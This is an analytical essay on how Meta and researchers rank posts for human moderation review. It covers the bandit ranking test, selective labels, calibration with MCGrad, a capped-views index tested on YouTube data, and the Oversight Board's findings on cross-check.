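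When a reviewer becomes free, the software picks the post whose Integrity Value is changing fastest, which isn't always the post with the highest value. This follows a rule from scheduling theory: do first the job for which an hour's delay does the most harm. If two posts are equally severe, one that will get 20,000 views today should be reviewed before one that will get 100,000 views over the next month. In an August 2026 paper, Gocmen and colleagues list this rule among those still in use and summarize it as recent views multiplied by violation probability. They argue that it does badly when future views are uncertain.

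It is unclear how this fits with the constant. Its rate of change is zero, so if the software ranked posts strictly by rate of change, the constant would drop out and B would fall back down the queue. Perhaps Meta's implementation keeps the constant in a way the paper doesn't describe. Otherwise the constant would affect only the metric Meta uses to judge the system, not the order of the queue.

Integrity Value also lacks the escalation formula's waiting term, which raises an urgent report's priority the longer it waits. A post in the main ranking usually loses priority over time because it has fewer views still to come, so if reviewers don't reach it while it is spreading, they probably never will.

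### The August 2021 test

Meta tested the new bandit ranking against WPIE from 9 to 20 August 2021, in markets including North America, Germany and Burmese speakers in Myanmar. Reviewers handled 1,184,526 jobs under WPIE and 963,908 under the bandit. Avadhanula and colleagues report that, with reviewer capacity held fixed, the bandit raised total Integrity Value by 13%. They estimate that WPIE would have needed about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year to match it.

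The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the improvement is barely statistically significant and could be anything from trivial to very large. The interval is wide for a test with more than two million jobs, probably because a few extremely popular posts account for much of the Integrity Value and chance determines which side of the test they land on. The researchers give no separate results by market, so a gain in some languages could hide a loss in others.

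It is also unclear why the bandit's reviewers handled 19% fewer jobs than WPIE's. The two sides may have had different amounts of reviewer time, in which case the researchers must have adjusted for it. Or the bandit may have chosen posts that take longer to judge, which is possible because Integrity Value, unlike QUEST's review value, does not account for review time. If the 13% compares totals for equal hours of work, the average job was worth about 39% more under the bandit.

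The estimate of 780,000 hours can't refer to all of Meta's reviewing at the time. Reviewers take the most valuable posts first, so 13% more value should require more than 13% more time. The original workload would then be at most 6 million hours a year, or about 3,000 full-time reviewers working 2,000 hours each, but Meta had around 15,000 reviewers. The estimate probably covers only some markets or types of review, though the paper doesn't specify which.

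Meta removed the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets from the test midway because of world events. The paper doesn't name the events, but the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August, and Dari and Pashto are the main languages of Afghanistan. It was reasonable not to experiment on people during a crisis, but Meta had designed the bandit to respond to sudden changes in what people post, and the test excluded the places where the change was probably greatest.

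The more basic problem is that Integrity Value counts the views Meta predicts a post would have received, not views it knows it prevented. If the prediction is too high for certain kinds of post, a ranking that favors them will score well without protecting more people. Predictions are hard to check for the posts Meta removes, which are the posts where it most needs them to be accurate. Removal ends a post's view history, so nobody can observe how many views it would otherwise have had. Haimovich and colleagues acknowledge that removals can make it difficult or impossible to judge a prediction for a fixed period.

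The results received little outside scrutiny. Avadhanula and colleagues presented them at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and the test used internal data that other researchers can't examine.

### The posts nobody reviewed

Even an accurate 13% gain in Integrity Value would not measure how many violations stayed up, because Meta adds up Integrity Value only over the posts it sends to reviewers. If users post twice as many violations next month and reviewers catch the same number, the total stays the same.

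This is the problem of selective labels, which Lakkaraju and colleagues named in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that person. If an algorithm predicts who will fail to appear, nobody can check its predictions about the defendants who stay in jail. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples from medical testing, child welfare, policing, lending and content moderation.

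Meta can learn from past data what it would lose by skipping a post that someone reviewed, but not what it would gain by reviewing a post that everyone skipped. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls a similar problem from working for a company that wanted to automate small loans. When the algorithm would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, repayment records showed which of them was right, but there were no such records when the algorithm would have approved a loan that the officer had refused. Reviewing a post gives Meta the kind of evidence that approving a loan gave the lender.

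Meta used a simulator that replayed reviews from the latest 30 days of data to choose the bandit's settings and to predict that it would beat WPIE. Such a simulator has no review results for posts that nobody reviewed, and Avadhanula and colleagues don't explain how it scored those posts when the bandit would have picked them.

A live test does better because reviewers label the choices of both rankings. D'Amour discusses a proof by Ben-Michael and colleagues that a randomized trial can reveal the difference in errors between two systems even when nobody can count either system's errors. If Meta divides posts between the two rankings at random, each side starts with about the same amount of harm, so the ranking that catches more harm also misses less, by about the same amount.

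If WPIE catches 100 units of harm and the bandit catches 113, the test would show a gain of 13% regardless of how much harm there is in total. If there were 120 units, the bandit would reduce the harm missed from 20 units to 7, which nearly solves the problem. If there were 10,000, it would reduce the harm missed from 9,900 units to 9,887, and users would hardly notice.

The proof also depends on neither side of a trial affecting the other. Makhijani and colleagues had warned a year earlier that Facebook's shared reviewers make this hard to guarantee. The 2022 paper doesn't explain how Meta dealt with the problem. If reviewers switched between the two sides, part of the measured difference could have come from how they divided their time.

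The bandit's margin for uncertainty fills in only some of the missing labels. The software multiplies the margin by the model's raw score, so a post that every model scores at zero stays at zero, however uncertain the multipliers are. Meta can therefore learn which models to trust more, but not which violations they all miss. QUEST's virality formula could find some of these violations because it doesn't use violation probability, but only among popular posts.

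A random audit, in which reviewers check a sample of posts regardless of rank, would supply the missing total. Meta's prevalence surveys come close, but each produces a single estimate for a type of violation. To evaluate the ranking, Meta would also need to know which violating posts in the sample had been in the queue, and how far down. It could work this out from its own records, but neither paper includes this analysis.

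### Calibration within groups

As Avadhanula and colleagues describe it, the rescaling in the 2022 paper applies one multiplier to every post in a band of a model's scores, regardless of author or language. The multiplier can therefore be wrong for particular groups even if it is right on average.

Suppose a classifier gives a violation probability of 0.3 to 2,000 posts, half in one language and half in another. If 500 posts in the first language and 100 in the second are violations, the classifier looks calibrated across all the posts, but the true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1. A ranking that multiplies probability by severity and views will then give posts in the first language only 60% of the priority they should have, and posts in the second three times what they should have. Reviewers who work in both languages will spend too much time on the second.

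Common calibration methods don't fix this, because they apply the same correction to all of a model's scores. Temperature scaling, for example, makes all the scores more or less extreme together. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that act as moderators, found that temperature scaling reduced calibration error for every model without changing any of their decisions. That makes a threshold easier to interpret, but the posts stay in the same order. To move posts in the first language ahead of posts in the second, the correction has to differ between the two languages.

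Meta has since built a tool that does this, MCGrad (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025). It is a method for multicalibration, which means calibration within many overlapping groups at once. Earlier methods required engineers to define the groups in advance, such as "adults in the United States", and many of Meta's engineers struggled to decide which groups mattered. With MCGrad, they list only the relevant features, such as age and country, and the software looks for the groups itself.

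It does so with decision trees, which split data into smaller and smaller groups by applying simple tests to each item. MCGrad gives the trees the original model's score as well as the listed features, so they can find combinations where the score is wrong, such as scores around 0.3 in one language. The software corrects those scores, but a correction in one place can cause errors in another, so it repeats the process on the corrected scores. After each round it checks the results on data it has set aside, and it stops when they no longer improve. If the first round makes the results worse, it keeps the original scores.

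MCGrad needed 20 or more rounds on some of the researchers' 11 public datasets, and stopping after one round more than doubled the calibration error within groups on 6 of them. With all its rounds, MCGrad had the lowest error on 10 of the 11 datasets and reduced it by 56% on average. When the researchers looked only at groups defined in advance, it came first on 5 of the 11, against rival methods that were given those groups. The datasets cover subjects such as income, credit and medical visits, and none involves content moderation.

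Meta now uses MCGrad in hundreds of models, which together make over a million predictions a second. On one of its platforms, engineers tested it on 27 live models whose scores already had a simpler correction. MCGrad was significantly better for 24 of them and replaced the old version. On a second platform, they compared 120 models with and without it. Calibration error fell for 86% of the models, and the median change was a 54% reduction. A measure of how well the scores separate positive from negative cases improved for 77%.

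These are stronger results than the bandit's 13%, because they cover many models and two kinds of comparison. But Tax and colleagues don't say how many of the models, if any, moderate content. They mention moderation only as one of several areas where calibration is useful. No one has published a test of whether MCGrad changed the order of a review queue or prevented more views of harmful content.

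MCGrad did not harm the original model on the public datasets. In production, however, calibration error rose by at least 7.6% for the worst tenth of the 120 models, and by at least 26% for the worst tenth of 65 models that Meta examined in a later period. *Beyond average* (Barlow and Titherington, 2026) nevertheless states that the method is guaranteed not to harm the original model. The article is from the London School of Economics, where one of MCGrad's developers works.

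Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the bad results and attributed most of them to engineers' mistakes in setting up the data. In some cases the training examples came from a different population than the test examples. This mismatch is normal in a review queue, even without a mistake, because reviewers label the posts that ranked high but the classifier has to score every post. MCGrad's built-in check wouldn't detect the difference if the data it sets aside also came from reviewed posts. The researchers also warn that MCGrad can make predictions worse when the data change after training, which happens whenever users find a new way around the rules.

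## Ranking posts whose future views are unknown

Better calibration improves a platform's estimate of whether a post breaks the rules. Meta's formulas also need an estimate of how many more people will see the post, which can be harder to get right. A new video may reach a few hundred people or several million, and often nobody can tell which until it has been online for a while.

Gocmen and colleagues argue that a ranking should allow for uncertainty about a post's future views. In a paper released in May 2025 and revised in August 2026, they propose that reviewers sometimes leave a suspicious post up a little longer to see whether it spreads, and meanwhile review a post whose audience is easier to predict.

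### How view prediction works

The predicted views in Integrity Value come from a model by Haimovich and colleagues. The model needs only two estimates for each post: how many views it will get over a fixed period, such as the next day, and how quickly interest is fading. Their software estimates both with decision trees trained on past posts, and a formula extends the forecast to any other period. For example, a post that should get 6,000 views over the next day, with a fading rate of 0.5 per day, should get about 13,200 views over four days and about 15,200 in total.

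The trees use 1,889 features. A post's own view counts to date are by far the most useful for predicting the size of its audience. Information about the page that published the post, such as its number of followers and the views on its other posts, helps most in predicting how quickly interest fades. The forecast depends very little on what the post says, since language, media type and other properties of the content contribute only 1 to 2%.

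The researchers tested the model on 100,000 public page posts from October 2020. Half of its predictions of a post's eventual views were off by more than 56%, compared with 70% for a version of SEISMIC, an existing method. For posts with fewer than 1,000 views, half of the model's predictions were off by more than 65%. The model was better at predicting the order of posts, which matters more for a queue than exact view counts. The rank correlation between predicted and actual views was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect order, but it was 0.71 for posts with fewer than 1,000 views.

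Moderators had already reviewed all 100,000 posts and found no violations. That probably made the test easier to run, because Facebook had no reason to remove the posts and cut their view histories short. But it leaves open whether the model works as well for posts that do break the rules.

A single forecast also doesn't show how uncertain it is. Haimovich and colleagues show a page post that had several bursts of views, some days after publication, as people reshared it. The model can raise its forecast once a burst begins, but it can't predict the burst. A forecast of 10,000 views might mean that a post will almost certainly get about 10,000, or that it has a 1% chance of getting a million and will otherwise get none. If one post of each kind has the same violation probability and severity, a ranking based on the forecast gives them equal priority.

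### The rules that platforms use

Gocmen and colleagues compare their proposal with three ranking rules that they describe as current practice. The probability rule ranks posts by violation probability, highest first. They attribute it to LinkedIn, citing a 2023 article on the company's engineering blog. The recent-views rule multiplies the violation probability by the number of views in the latest period, and for this they cite Avadhanula and colleagues' paper on Meta's bandit ranking. The remaining-views rule, which they cite to Makhijani and colleagues, multiplies the probability by predicted future views.

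The remaining-views rule has the weakest evidence of actual use. Gocmen and colleagues write that LinkedIn has deployed the probability rule and Meta has deployed the recent-views rule, but that Makhijani and colleagues "considered" the remaining-views rule in their paper on a simulator.

Both rules attributed to Meta also leave out severity, and the remaining-views rule leaves out review time, so improving on them doesn't necessarily mean improving on Meta's actual ranking.

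The recent-views and remaining-views rules both follow principles from queueing theory that researchers have proved optimal or nearly optimal under certain conditions. The proofs assume that the scheduler knows in advance how the harm from waiting will grow for each job, but nobody knows in advance how a post's views will grow.

### A text post and a video

Gocmen and colleagues show the problem with a small example. In each period, one text post and one video arrive, and reviewers can check only one post. Half of the videos get a little attention and then no more, while the other half spread. Nobody can tell the two kinds of video apart in the first period. The table gives the harm each post does while it stays up.

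| Post | Harm in the first period | Harm in each of the next four periods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text post | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Video that stops | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Video that spreads | 3 | 6 | 27 |

The recent-views rule picks the new video because 3 is more than 2. The remaining-views rule also picks it, because a new video's expected harm is 15, the average of 3 and 27, while a text post's is 10. Under either rule, reviewers review only new videos.

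The paper doesn't calculate the long-run harm this causes, but it works out to an average of 10 units per period. Reviewers catch every video immediately, so the videos do no harm. One text post arrives each period, stays up for its full five periods, and does 10 units of harm.

Now suppose reviewers wait one period after each new video arrives and review it only if it has started to spread. Every video does 3 units of harm while they wait. Half of the videos then spread, and these take up half of the reviews. Reviewers use the other half on newly arrived text posts, which leaves half of the text posts online, where they do an average of 5 units of harm per period. The total harm is 8 units per period, 20% less than before.

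Waiting avoids spending reviews on videos that soon stop getting views on their own. Under the existing rules, half of all reviews go to these videos, and each prevents only 3 units of harm. But waiting also allows whatever harm a new video does in its first period. If that harm were more than 5 units, it would be better to review the video immediately.

### The price of a review

Gocmen and colleagues adapt the ski-rental problem to work out when waiting is worthwhile. In that problem, a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last chooses each morning between renting skis and buying them. Leaving a post up for another period is like renting, and the rent is the harm the post does in that period. Reviewing the post is like buying, because it happens once and the harm then stops.

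Reviewing a post takes time that reviewers could have spent on another post. The value of that time is therefore the harm that one additional review would prevent. In the example, this value is 10, because reviewers would use an extra review on a text post that would otherwise stay up.

Each post's place in the queue depends on the cost of postponing its review:

index = harm in this period + expected cost from the next period on

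The expected cost assumes that reviewers will make the best choice in every later period. They can always stop the harm by paying for a review, so a post's later cost can't exceed the price of a review.

With a price of 10, a new text post scores 2 + 8 = 10. A video that has started to spread would do another 18 units of harm after the current period, but only 10 of them count, so it scores 6 + 10 = 16. A new video has a 50% chance of spreading, so it scores 3 + 5 = 8, compared with 15 under the remaining-views rule. Reviewers should therefore take spreading videos first, then new text posts, then new videos, which is the order that reduced the cost to 8.

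The price depends on how scarce reviewers are. Gocmen and colleagues calculate it from a simplified version of the queue in which posts and reviewers arrive smoothly, without random variation. If there are enough reviewers for every post, the price is zero and only the current period's harm counts, as in the recent-views rule. When the price is very high, later harm counts in full, as in the remaining-views rule. At prices in between, the new index is a compromise between the two rules.

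### Capping the predicted views

Calculating the full index would be difficult on a real platform, because the software would have to work out the best sequence of choices for every way a post's views might develop. The researchers suggest a simpler version:

index = violation probability × (views in the last period + predicted capped views)

Capped views are a post's remaining views or a fixed limit, whichever is smaller. Suppose two posts have the same violation probability and no views in the last period. One will certainly get 8,000 more views. The other has a 1% chance of getting a million and will otherwise get none, so its expected views are 10,000 and the remaining-views rule ranks it first. With a cap of 20,000, the first post still counts as 8,000 views, but the second counts as only 1% of 20,000, or 200. If the second post starts to spread, its score will jump and reviewers can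 check it then.

Engineers would need to train a new model to predict capped views. Applying the cap to an ordinary forecast would change nothing here, because the forecast of 10,000 views is already below the cap of 20,000. Gocmen and colleagues point out that engineers could reuse the training process for platforms' existing models.

The simpler version gives the same scores as the full index in the example of the text post and the video. In general, it underestimates the harm of waiting because it assumes reviewers will know in advance which posts deserve a review. In reality, some people see a post while the platform is still finding out whether it deserves one.

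It also caps a post's views before multiplying them by the violation probability, whereas the ski-rental reasoning caps harm at the price of a review. If the violation probability is 0.1, a post's future views can add at most a tenth of the cap to its score. As a result, very popular posts that are probably harmless rank lower than they would under the ski-rental reasoning.

### What the researchers proved

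Gocmen and colleagues prove that the full index is asymptotically optimal. As the numbers of posts and reviewers grow together, the gap between the index's total harm and the minimum that any ranking could achieve without knowing the future shrinks relative to the total harm. The gap grows roughly with the square root of the platform's size, while the harm grows in proportion to size. On a platform 100 times as large, the gap would be about a tenth as large relative to the harm.

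The proof assumes that more posts arrive than people can review, which is true of large platforms. The other conditions are less realistic. The platform must know the probabilities that govern how views develop, and in each period every post must have at least some minimum chance of getting no more views. The average numbers of new posts and available reviewers must stay constant. A review must also end the harm, so the model does not account for reviewers who wrongly clear a post.

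If the platform estimates the index with some error, the extra harm is at most proportional to the largest error. This matters because the simpler version is only an estimate of the full index.

For a platform of realistic size, however, the theorem guarantees almost nothing. Suppose that up to a million posts arrive per period, that they last at most 237 periods, and that each has a 10% chance per period of getting no more views. With these numbers, the researchers' formula gives a maximum gap more than 300,000 times the harm that would occur if nobody reviewed anything. Mathematicians often accept very loose constants in such proofs, and the index probably performs far better than this, but the evidence for that has to come from simulations.

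### The YouTube simulations

The main simulation uses the daily view counts of 14,041 YouTube videos, from the dataset used in *Expecting to be HIP* (2016), a paper on predicting popularity. The least popular video had 18 views and the most popular had more than 509 million. Gocmen and colleagues trained their prediction models on half of the videos and tested the rankings on the other half.

The researchers had no information about which videos broke YouTube's rules, so they gave each one a random violation probability between 0 and 1, then decided by chance whether it was a violation. On average, 100 videos entered the queue each day, and reviewers could handle between 1 and 20 of them. They counted the views that violating videos received before review, which is the same kind of harm that prevalence measures.

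The capped index led to at least 3.6% fewer of these views than either the recent-views or the remaining-views rule, at every level of review capacity. It needed 11% to 20% fewer reviews to match the results of those rules. Gocmen and colleagues call this a saving in reviewer hours, which assumes that every review takes the same amount of time.

As in Meta's bandit test, the percentage is larger for reviews than for views because the last reviews of the day prevent the least harm.

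A version of the index that used the videos' actual future views did much better than any of the rules, so prediction errors still make the rankings much worse. Better models could avoid some of these errors, but others are inevitable because a video's success depends partly on chance.

The capped index may have performed better partly because capping makes views easier to predict, which made its forecasts more stable. The remaining-views rule had to rely on a model trained on a few enormous successes, including one extremely viral video that distorted its errors. The model for capped views didn't have this problem. The researchers didn't test this effect separately from the effect of waiting for information, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from waiting.

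The simulation also didn't use the cap that the theory calls for, which is the value of an extra review. Gocmen and colleagues set the cap at 9,885,761 views, which only 1% of the training videos exceeded. That may be about right for a platform that can review 1% of its queue. If the platform can review 20%, an extra review would go to a much less popular video, so the cap should be lower. A cap that changed with review capacity might have done better, but the paper doesn't report testing one.

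### Changing the assumptions

The researchers repeated the simulation with artificial data designed to resemble ordinary users' posts. This time, the capped index reduced violating views by 0.6% to 6% and the number of reviews needed by 10% to 20%. Posts that faded quickly were somewhat less likely to be violations in this data, so the result doesn't depend on views and violations being unrelated.

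The gains were smaller for advertisements. An advertising system usually tests several ads from a campaign and then shows the best one at a steady rate. Recent views therefore predict future views well, and there is less to learn by waiting. The capped index beat the other rules only when reviewers could handle more than about 2% of the queue, and it saved several percent of reviewer hours compared with the recent-views rule.

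Errors in the violation probability made every ranking worse. When Gocmen and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.27 in either direction, the capped index generally kept its advantage on the YouTube data and the artificial user posts. For ads, it did worse than the best alternative when the errors were large. The errors were independent from post to post, so the simulations don't cover a classifier whose estimates are consistently too high or too low for posts in a particular language.

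Another test let the violation probability change as users reported posts. In each period, a violating post had a 10% chance of attracting a report and a permitted post a 1% chance, so a report multiplied the odds of a violation by ten. The ordinary capped index worked well when the initial probabilities were right, but did much worse when they were far too low, between 0.1% and 1%. In that case, a modified version that directly predicted future views of violating content clearly beat the other rankings.

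Training the modified version requires complete view histories of posts that broke the rules, and platforms try to remove such posts quickly. The researchers note that a platform could leave some of them up to collect the data, but that this would be harmful. Their main method therefore predicts views and violations separately.

In the last test, the software learned violation probabilities from real comments with human labels. The researchers attached these comments at random to the YouTube view histories. They trained the initial model on Wikipedia comments and tested the rankings on comments from another site, Civil Comments. The table shows views of violating content, in hundreds of millions, when the software kept learning from new reviews using a method based on Meta's bandit ranking.

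| Share of queue that people can review | Recent-views rule | Remaining-views rule | Capped index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.3 | 17.7 | 16.3 |
| 5% | 10.7 | 10.2 | 9.60 |
| 10% | 7.24 | 5.94 | 5.91 |
| 15% | 5.56 | 4.11 | 3.93 |

When the software learned from new reviews, the capped index was never worse than the alternatives, but its lead over the best of them ranged from nothing to about 6%, and was 0.5% at 10% review capacity. When the software didn't learn from new reviews, the remaining-views rule was very slightly better than the capped index at 10% capacity, and the recent-views rule was slightly better at 1% capacity. The main simulation's minimum gain of 3.6% therefore doesn't hold when the violation probabilities come from a classifier applied to unfamiliar material.

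### From simulation to platform

Gocmen and colleagues report no live test of the new index and no use of it on any platform. Two of them work at Meta, which also funded the research through an agreement with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers describe the capped version as easy to deploy and suggest that the savings could reach millions of reviewer hours a year. This is plausible if a saving of 11% applies to all the work of tens of thousands of reviewers, but the simulations simplify that work to a single queue with equally skilled reviewers who make no mistakes.

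A live test would also have to handle changes in the number of posts and in review capacity. The threshold for reviewing a post should rise when posts surge or when reviewers go home, as they did in March 2020, but the theory assumes that average posting rates and review capacity stay constant. The researchers leave this problem open, along with how to learn from removed posts, whose view histories end at removal.

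Each period in the YouTube simulation lasted a day. Haimovich and colleagues found that a typical Facebook page post gets 95% of its views within about three days, so waiting a day could miss much of its audience. A platform could update its scores far more often, but it would have less new information each time, and the simulation paper doesn't test how the gain depends on the interval.

Waiting is hardest to justify when harm doesn't depend on views. A suicide threat with ten viewers may need an immediate response. The theory could include severity in the harm caused by waiting, but the capped index that Gocmen and colleagues tested uses only violation probability and views. The index also doesn't account for copies people make while a post is up, as they did with the Christchurch video.

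## Meta's queues for catching wrongful removals

The rankings described so far determine which suspicious posts reviewers see first, so that harmful ones come down quickly. Meta also removes posts that break no rules, and it ranks suspected wrongful removals in separate queues. Many of the same reviewers work on both, so looking for wrongful removals leaves them less time to find violations.

According to the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day when the Board began its inquiry. If 99% of them were correct, Meta would still be making a million mistakes a day. The Board used the 99% figure as an illustration, not as a measured accuracy rate.

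Under its cross-check program, Meta gives some posts an extra human review before removing them. In the fall of 2021, reviewers completed several thousand cross-check jobs a day, according to Facebook's *Policy Advisory Opinion Request* (2021) to the Oversight Board. Even if they had completed 10,000 a day and each had prevented a wrongful removal, they would have prevented 1% of a million mistakes.

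The program has two parts. In General Secondary Review, software ranks posts from any account and sends the highest to reviewers. In Early Response Secondary Review, Meta guarantees the extra review to a list of selected accounts. A separate system, High Impact False Positive Override (HIPO), looks for mistakes among posts that Meta has already removed. The three systems treat a waiting post differently:

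| | General Secondary Review | List-based review | HIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible posts | Any account's, if they rank high enough | All posts by listed accounts | Any account's, if software suspects a mistake |
| While the post waits | It stays up | It usually stays up | It stays down |
| If nobody reviews it | Meta removes it after two to four days | It stays up | It stays down, unless it matches a post that reviewers have cleared |

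### From a list to a ranking

Facebook started cross-check in 2013. Its staff listed accounts for which a wrongful removal seemed especially risky, such as those of elected officials, journalists and important business partners. Until September 2020, most employees could add an account to the list. When Facebook's systems flagged a post from a listed account, it went into a queue, and until 2020 reviewers generally took the posts in order of arrival.

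Facebook then began to rank most of this queue by the sensitivity of the account, the severity of the suspected violation and the severity of the penalty. It used these factors to sort posts into three tiers. Contractors reviewed the low tier, and regional specialists reviewed the medium tier. Posts in the high tier also went to a team that knew the rules better. Within each tier, the most severe suspected violations came first.

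In September 2021, the public learned how far this special treatment went when the Wall Street Journal reported on documents from Frances Haugen. Facebook asked the Board for advice soon afterwards. The Board believes the company extended General Secondary Review to all users partly in response to the criticism. But the new ranking accounted for most cross-check reviews by October 2021, so Facebook must have started work on it before the Journal's report.

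The list remained, and Facebook said it held about 550,000 users and other entities (such as pages and groups) on 1 October 2021. In its call for public comments, the Oversight Board gave a figure of more than 660,000 for 16 October. The list changes all the time, but it seems unlikely to have grown by a fifth in two weeks, so the two figures probably cover different things.

### What the ranking favors

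General Secondary Review begins after software or a reviewer has decided that a post breaks a rule. Before Meta acts on that decision, a program called the cross-check ranker scores the post on five factors: how controversial or topical the subject is ("topic sensitivity"), how heavy the penalty would be ("enforcement severity"), how likely the decision is to be wrong, how many people the post is likely to reach, and "entity sensitivity", which depends on who posted it. Meta lists the same factors for HIPO except the penalty, perhaps because it has already imposed the penalty by then.

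Meta's main review queue uses factors similar to probability and reach, but the Oversight Board says topic and entity sensitivity carry the most weight. Entity sensitivity depends partly on how far up the company a complaint about a mistake would go. The highest rating is for accounts whose complaints might reach the chief executive or the chief operating officer. Meta introduced General Secondary Review to protect posts because of their content, but a post still moves up the queue if its author is influential.

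This may be partly because Facebook chose the factors by interviewing 14 of its own staff about which mistakes were riskiest. They worried most about mistakes that could make Facebook look as if it was deliberately limiting free expression. Facebook said it kept the interviews internal because its enforcement system is complicated to explain.

The five factors also leave out how much harm a post would do if it broke the rules. They include the severity of the penalty, whereas the 2020 tiers also included the severity of the suspected violation. The omission is strange because posts stay up while they wait for review. Meta has since said that it removes extremely severe content without waiting, but this doesn't change how the remaining posts are ranked.

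A high score doesn't guarantee a review either. Meta's regional specialists, called Market Teams, must deal with posts from listed accounts before they turn to General Secondary Review. They also handle posts from another program, which uses software to predict which posts will go viral. Contractors sometimes take the overflow. If nobody reaches a post within two to four days, it "times out" and Meta carries out the original decision.

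When people do review these posts, they usually find nothing wrong. Reviewers overturned about 80% of the original decisions in early 2022 and about 70% between March and May. The Board concluded that Meta was very probably removing many permitted posts when they timed out. That inference is fair, but the share of mistakes among those posts may be lower than 70%, because the ranking is supposed to put likely mistakes first. This is the selective labels problem again. Meta could measure the share by having reviewers check a random sample of posts that are about to time out.

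Meta told the Board that the overturn rate showed how effective cross-check was, and that it wanted the rate to be high. Judging cross-check this way has the same flaw as judging the main review queue by its share of removals, since a ranking can score well by picking obvious mistakes that hardly affect anyone. It also assumes that the later reviewer is right. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

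### Listed accounts and the backlog

Before Meta acts on a post from a listed account, at least two more reviewers must agree that it breaks the rules, including one from a Market Team and one from the Early Response Team. Early Response Team specialists can make exceptions, for example when a post is newsworthy, and can refer difficult cases to other departments or the company's leaders. If anyone finds no violation, the process ends and the post stays up.

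Requiring two reviewers to agree before a post is removed reduces wrongful removals but misses more violations. If each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, adding the second reviewer lowers the chance of removing a permitted post from 10% to 1%, but raises the chance of leaving up a post that breaks the rules from 10% to 19%.

The procedure is also slow. Meta aimed for the Market Team to finish its part in 12 to 120 hours, depending on the severity of the suspected violation. A final decision took more than five days on average. Posts from the United States took about 12 days on average, those from Afghanistan and Syria took about 17, and one post waited 222 days.

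The overall average was probably well above five days, unless Meta's figures come from different periods. Posts from the United States and Canada made up 42% of this queue at the time of the Board's briefing. If nearly all of them were American and took 12 days, the average would be about five days even if reviewers had decided every other post instantly.

Meta told the Board that it had never intended to run a permanent backlog, and that the posts left waiting were probably mild violations. The Board doubted this and cited the case of the footballer Neymar, who The Wall Street Journal reported had posted intimate images of another person without consent. The images stayed up for more than a day and received 56 million views, according to an internal review that The Guardian quoted. Meta blamed a backlog. The Board found it hard to understand how any system of priorities could fail to put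 such a post, from an account with more than 100 million followers, at the front of the queue. However, the incident dates from 2019, when reviewers still took cross-check posts largely in order of arrival, so it is better evidence against that older queue than against the ranked one.

The overturn rate for listed accounts varied between 30% and 90% over about a year. When it was 30%, reviewers confirmed that seven in ten posts broke the rules, but people could see and share those posts until then. North America accounted for 42% of the posts in the queue but 9% of Facebook's monthly users, so its users benefited disproportionately. The Board thought this reflected where Meta earns the most money per user.

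### Whether a post should stay up while it waits

When a platform isn't sure about a decision, people may see a violation if it leaves the post up in the meantime, or lose access to permitted content if it takes the post down. For news, a temporary removal can be as bad as a permanent one.

The overturn rate can be used to roughly compare these harms. Suppose that each post, permitted or violating, would get the same number of views while it waits, and that reviewers eventually judge every post correctly. A queue with an 80% overturn rate has four permitted posts for every violating one. Leaving them all up is better unless a view of a violating post does more than four times as much harm as blocking a view of a permitted one. With a 30% overturn rate, leaving them all up is better only if blocking a view of a permitted post does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a view of a violating one.

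By this measure, the case for leaving posts up is reasonable for General Secondary Review, but it was much weaker for list-based review when that queue's overturn rate was low. The decision should also depend on the suspected violation. A view of spam does little harm, so it makes sense to leave a doubtful post up. But one view of an intimate image can do far more than four times the harm of a brief mistaken removal.

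A longer wait increases both the harm of wrongly leaving a post up and the harm of wrongly taking it down, so it doesn't by itself favor either choice. It does make the eventual review less useful. Meta told the Board that most views come when a post is new, so by the time a reviewer decides on the fifth day, the earlier choice to leave the post up or take it down has largely determined how many people see it.

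Meta leaves posts up while they wait for General Secondary Review and removes any that time out. People can therefore see rule-breaking posts for two to four days before Meta removes them, and Meta also removes timed-out posts that don't break the rules.

The Oversight Board recommended that Meta immediately remove or hide posts it suspects of severe violations, with a notice in place of each hidden post. For other posts, it suggested measures short of removal, either a warning screen or showing the post to fewer people. Meta had told the Board that it generally put preventing mistakes ahead of reducing views of violating content because of "the perception of censorship". The Board took this to mean that business concerns might come before human rights.

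Delay can even change which decision is right. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a video of a crowd in a Haitian police station trying to reach a suspected gang member in a locked cell. One person shouts that they are going to break the lock, according to Meta's *Haitian Police Station Video*. Meta took nearly three weeks to remove the video. That December, the Oversight Board agreed that the video broke Meta's rule against incitement to violence, but the majority decided that Meta should have left it up as newsworthy because the risk had fallen by the time Meta acted. On this reasoning, Meta should have removed the video in the first hours, but not three weeks later.

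### Meta's defense and its response

Meta defends cross-check mainly by arguing that ordinary moderation often makes mistakes when context matters. It gave the Board examples of people who repost racist abuse to condemn it, journalists who cover armed groups, and women who share photographs after breast surgery. In Facebook's 2021 request, the company also acknowledged that cross-check helps it manage relationships with business partners, but stressed that listed accounts must follow the same rules as everyone else.

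Several of the Board's own cases involve such mistakes, but the mistakes are a better reason for General Secondary Review than for the list. Meta had a team to make sure all eligible government officials were on the list, but no comprehensive system for finding a country's journalists and human rights defenders. A reporter unknown to Meta's staff could get extra review only through the ranking, in the reviewer time left over from listed accounts.

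The Board made 32 recommendations. Meta promised to carry out 11 fully and 15 in part, refused five, and said it was still assessing one. It committed to eliminating the backlog for listed accounts and setting firm deadlines for reviews. It also said it would consider letting posts from listed accounts time out when volumes surge, as other users' posts already did.

Some of the partial acceptances changed little. The Board asked Meta to stop giving listed accounts automatic priority over posts that the ranking selected. Meta marked this as "implementing in part", but it offered to explore letting reviewers in both systems consider context. That could improve the decisions without changing who gets reviewed first.

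Meta also refused to publish how many views posts later found to break its rules collect while they wait for review. This is the most direct measure of the harm cross-check does to other users. The company said it already publishes prevalence, but that figure doesn't separate cross-check's share.

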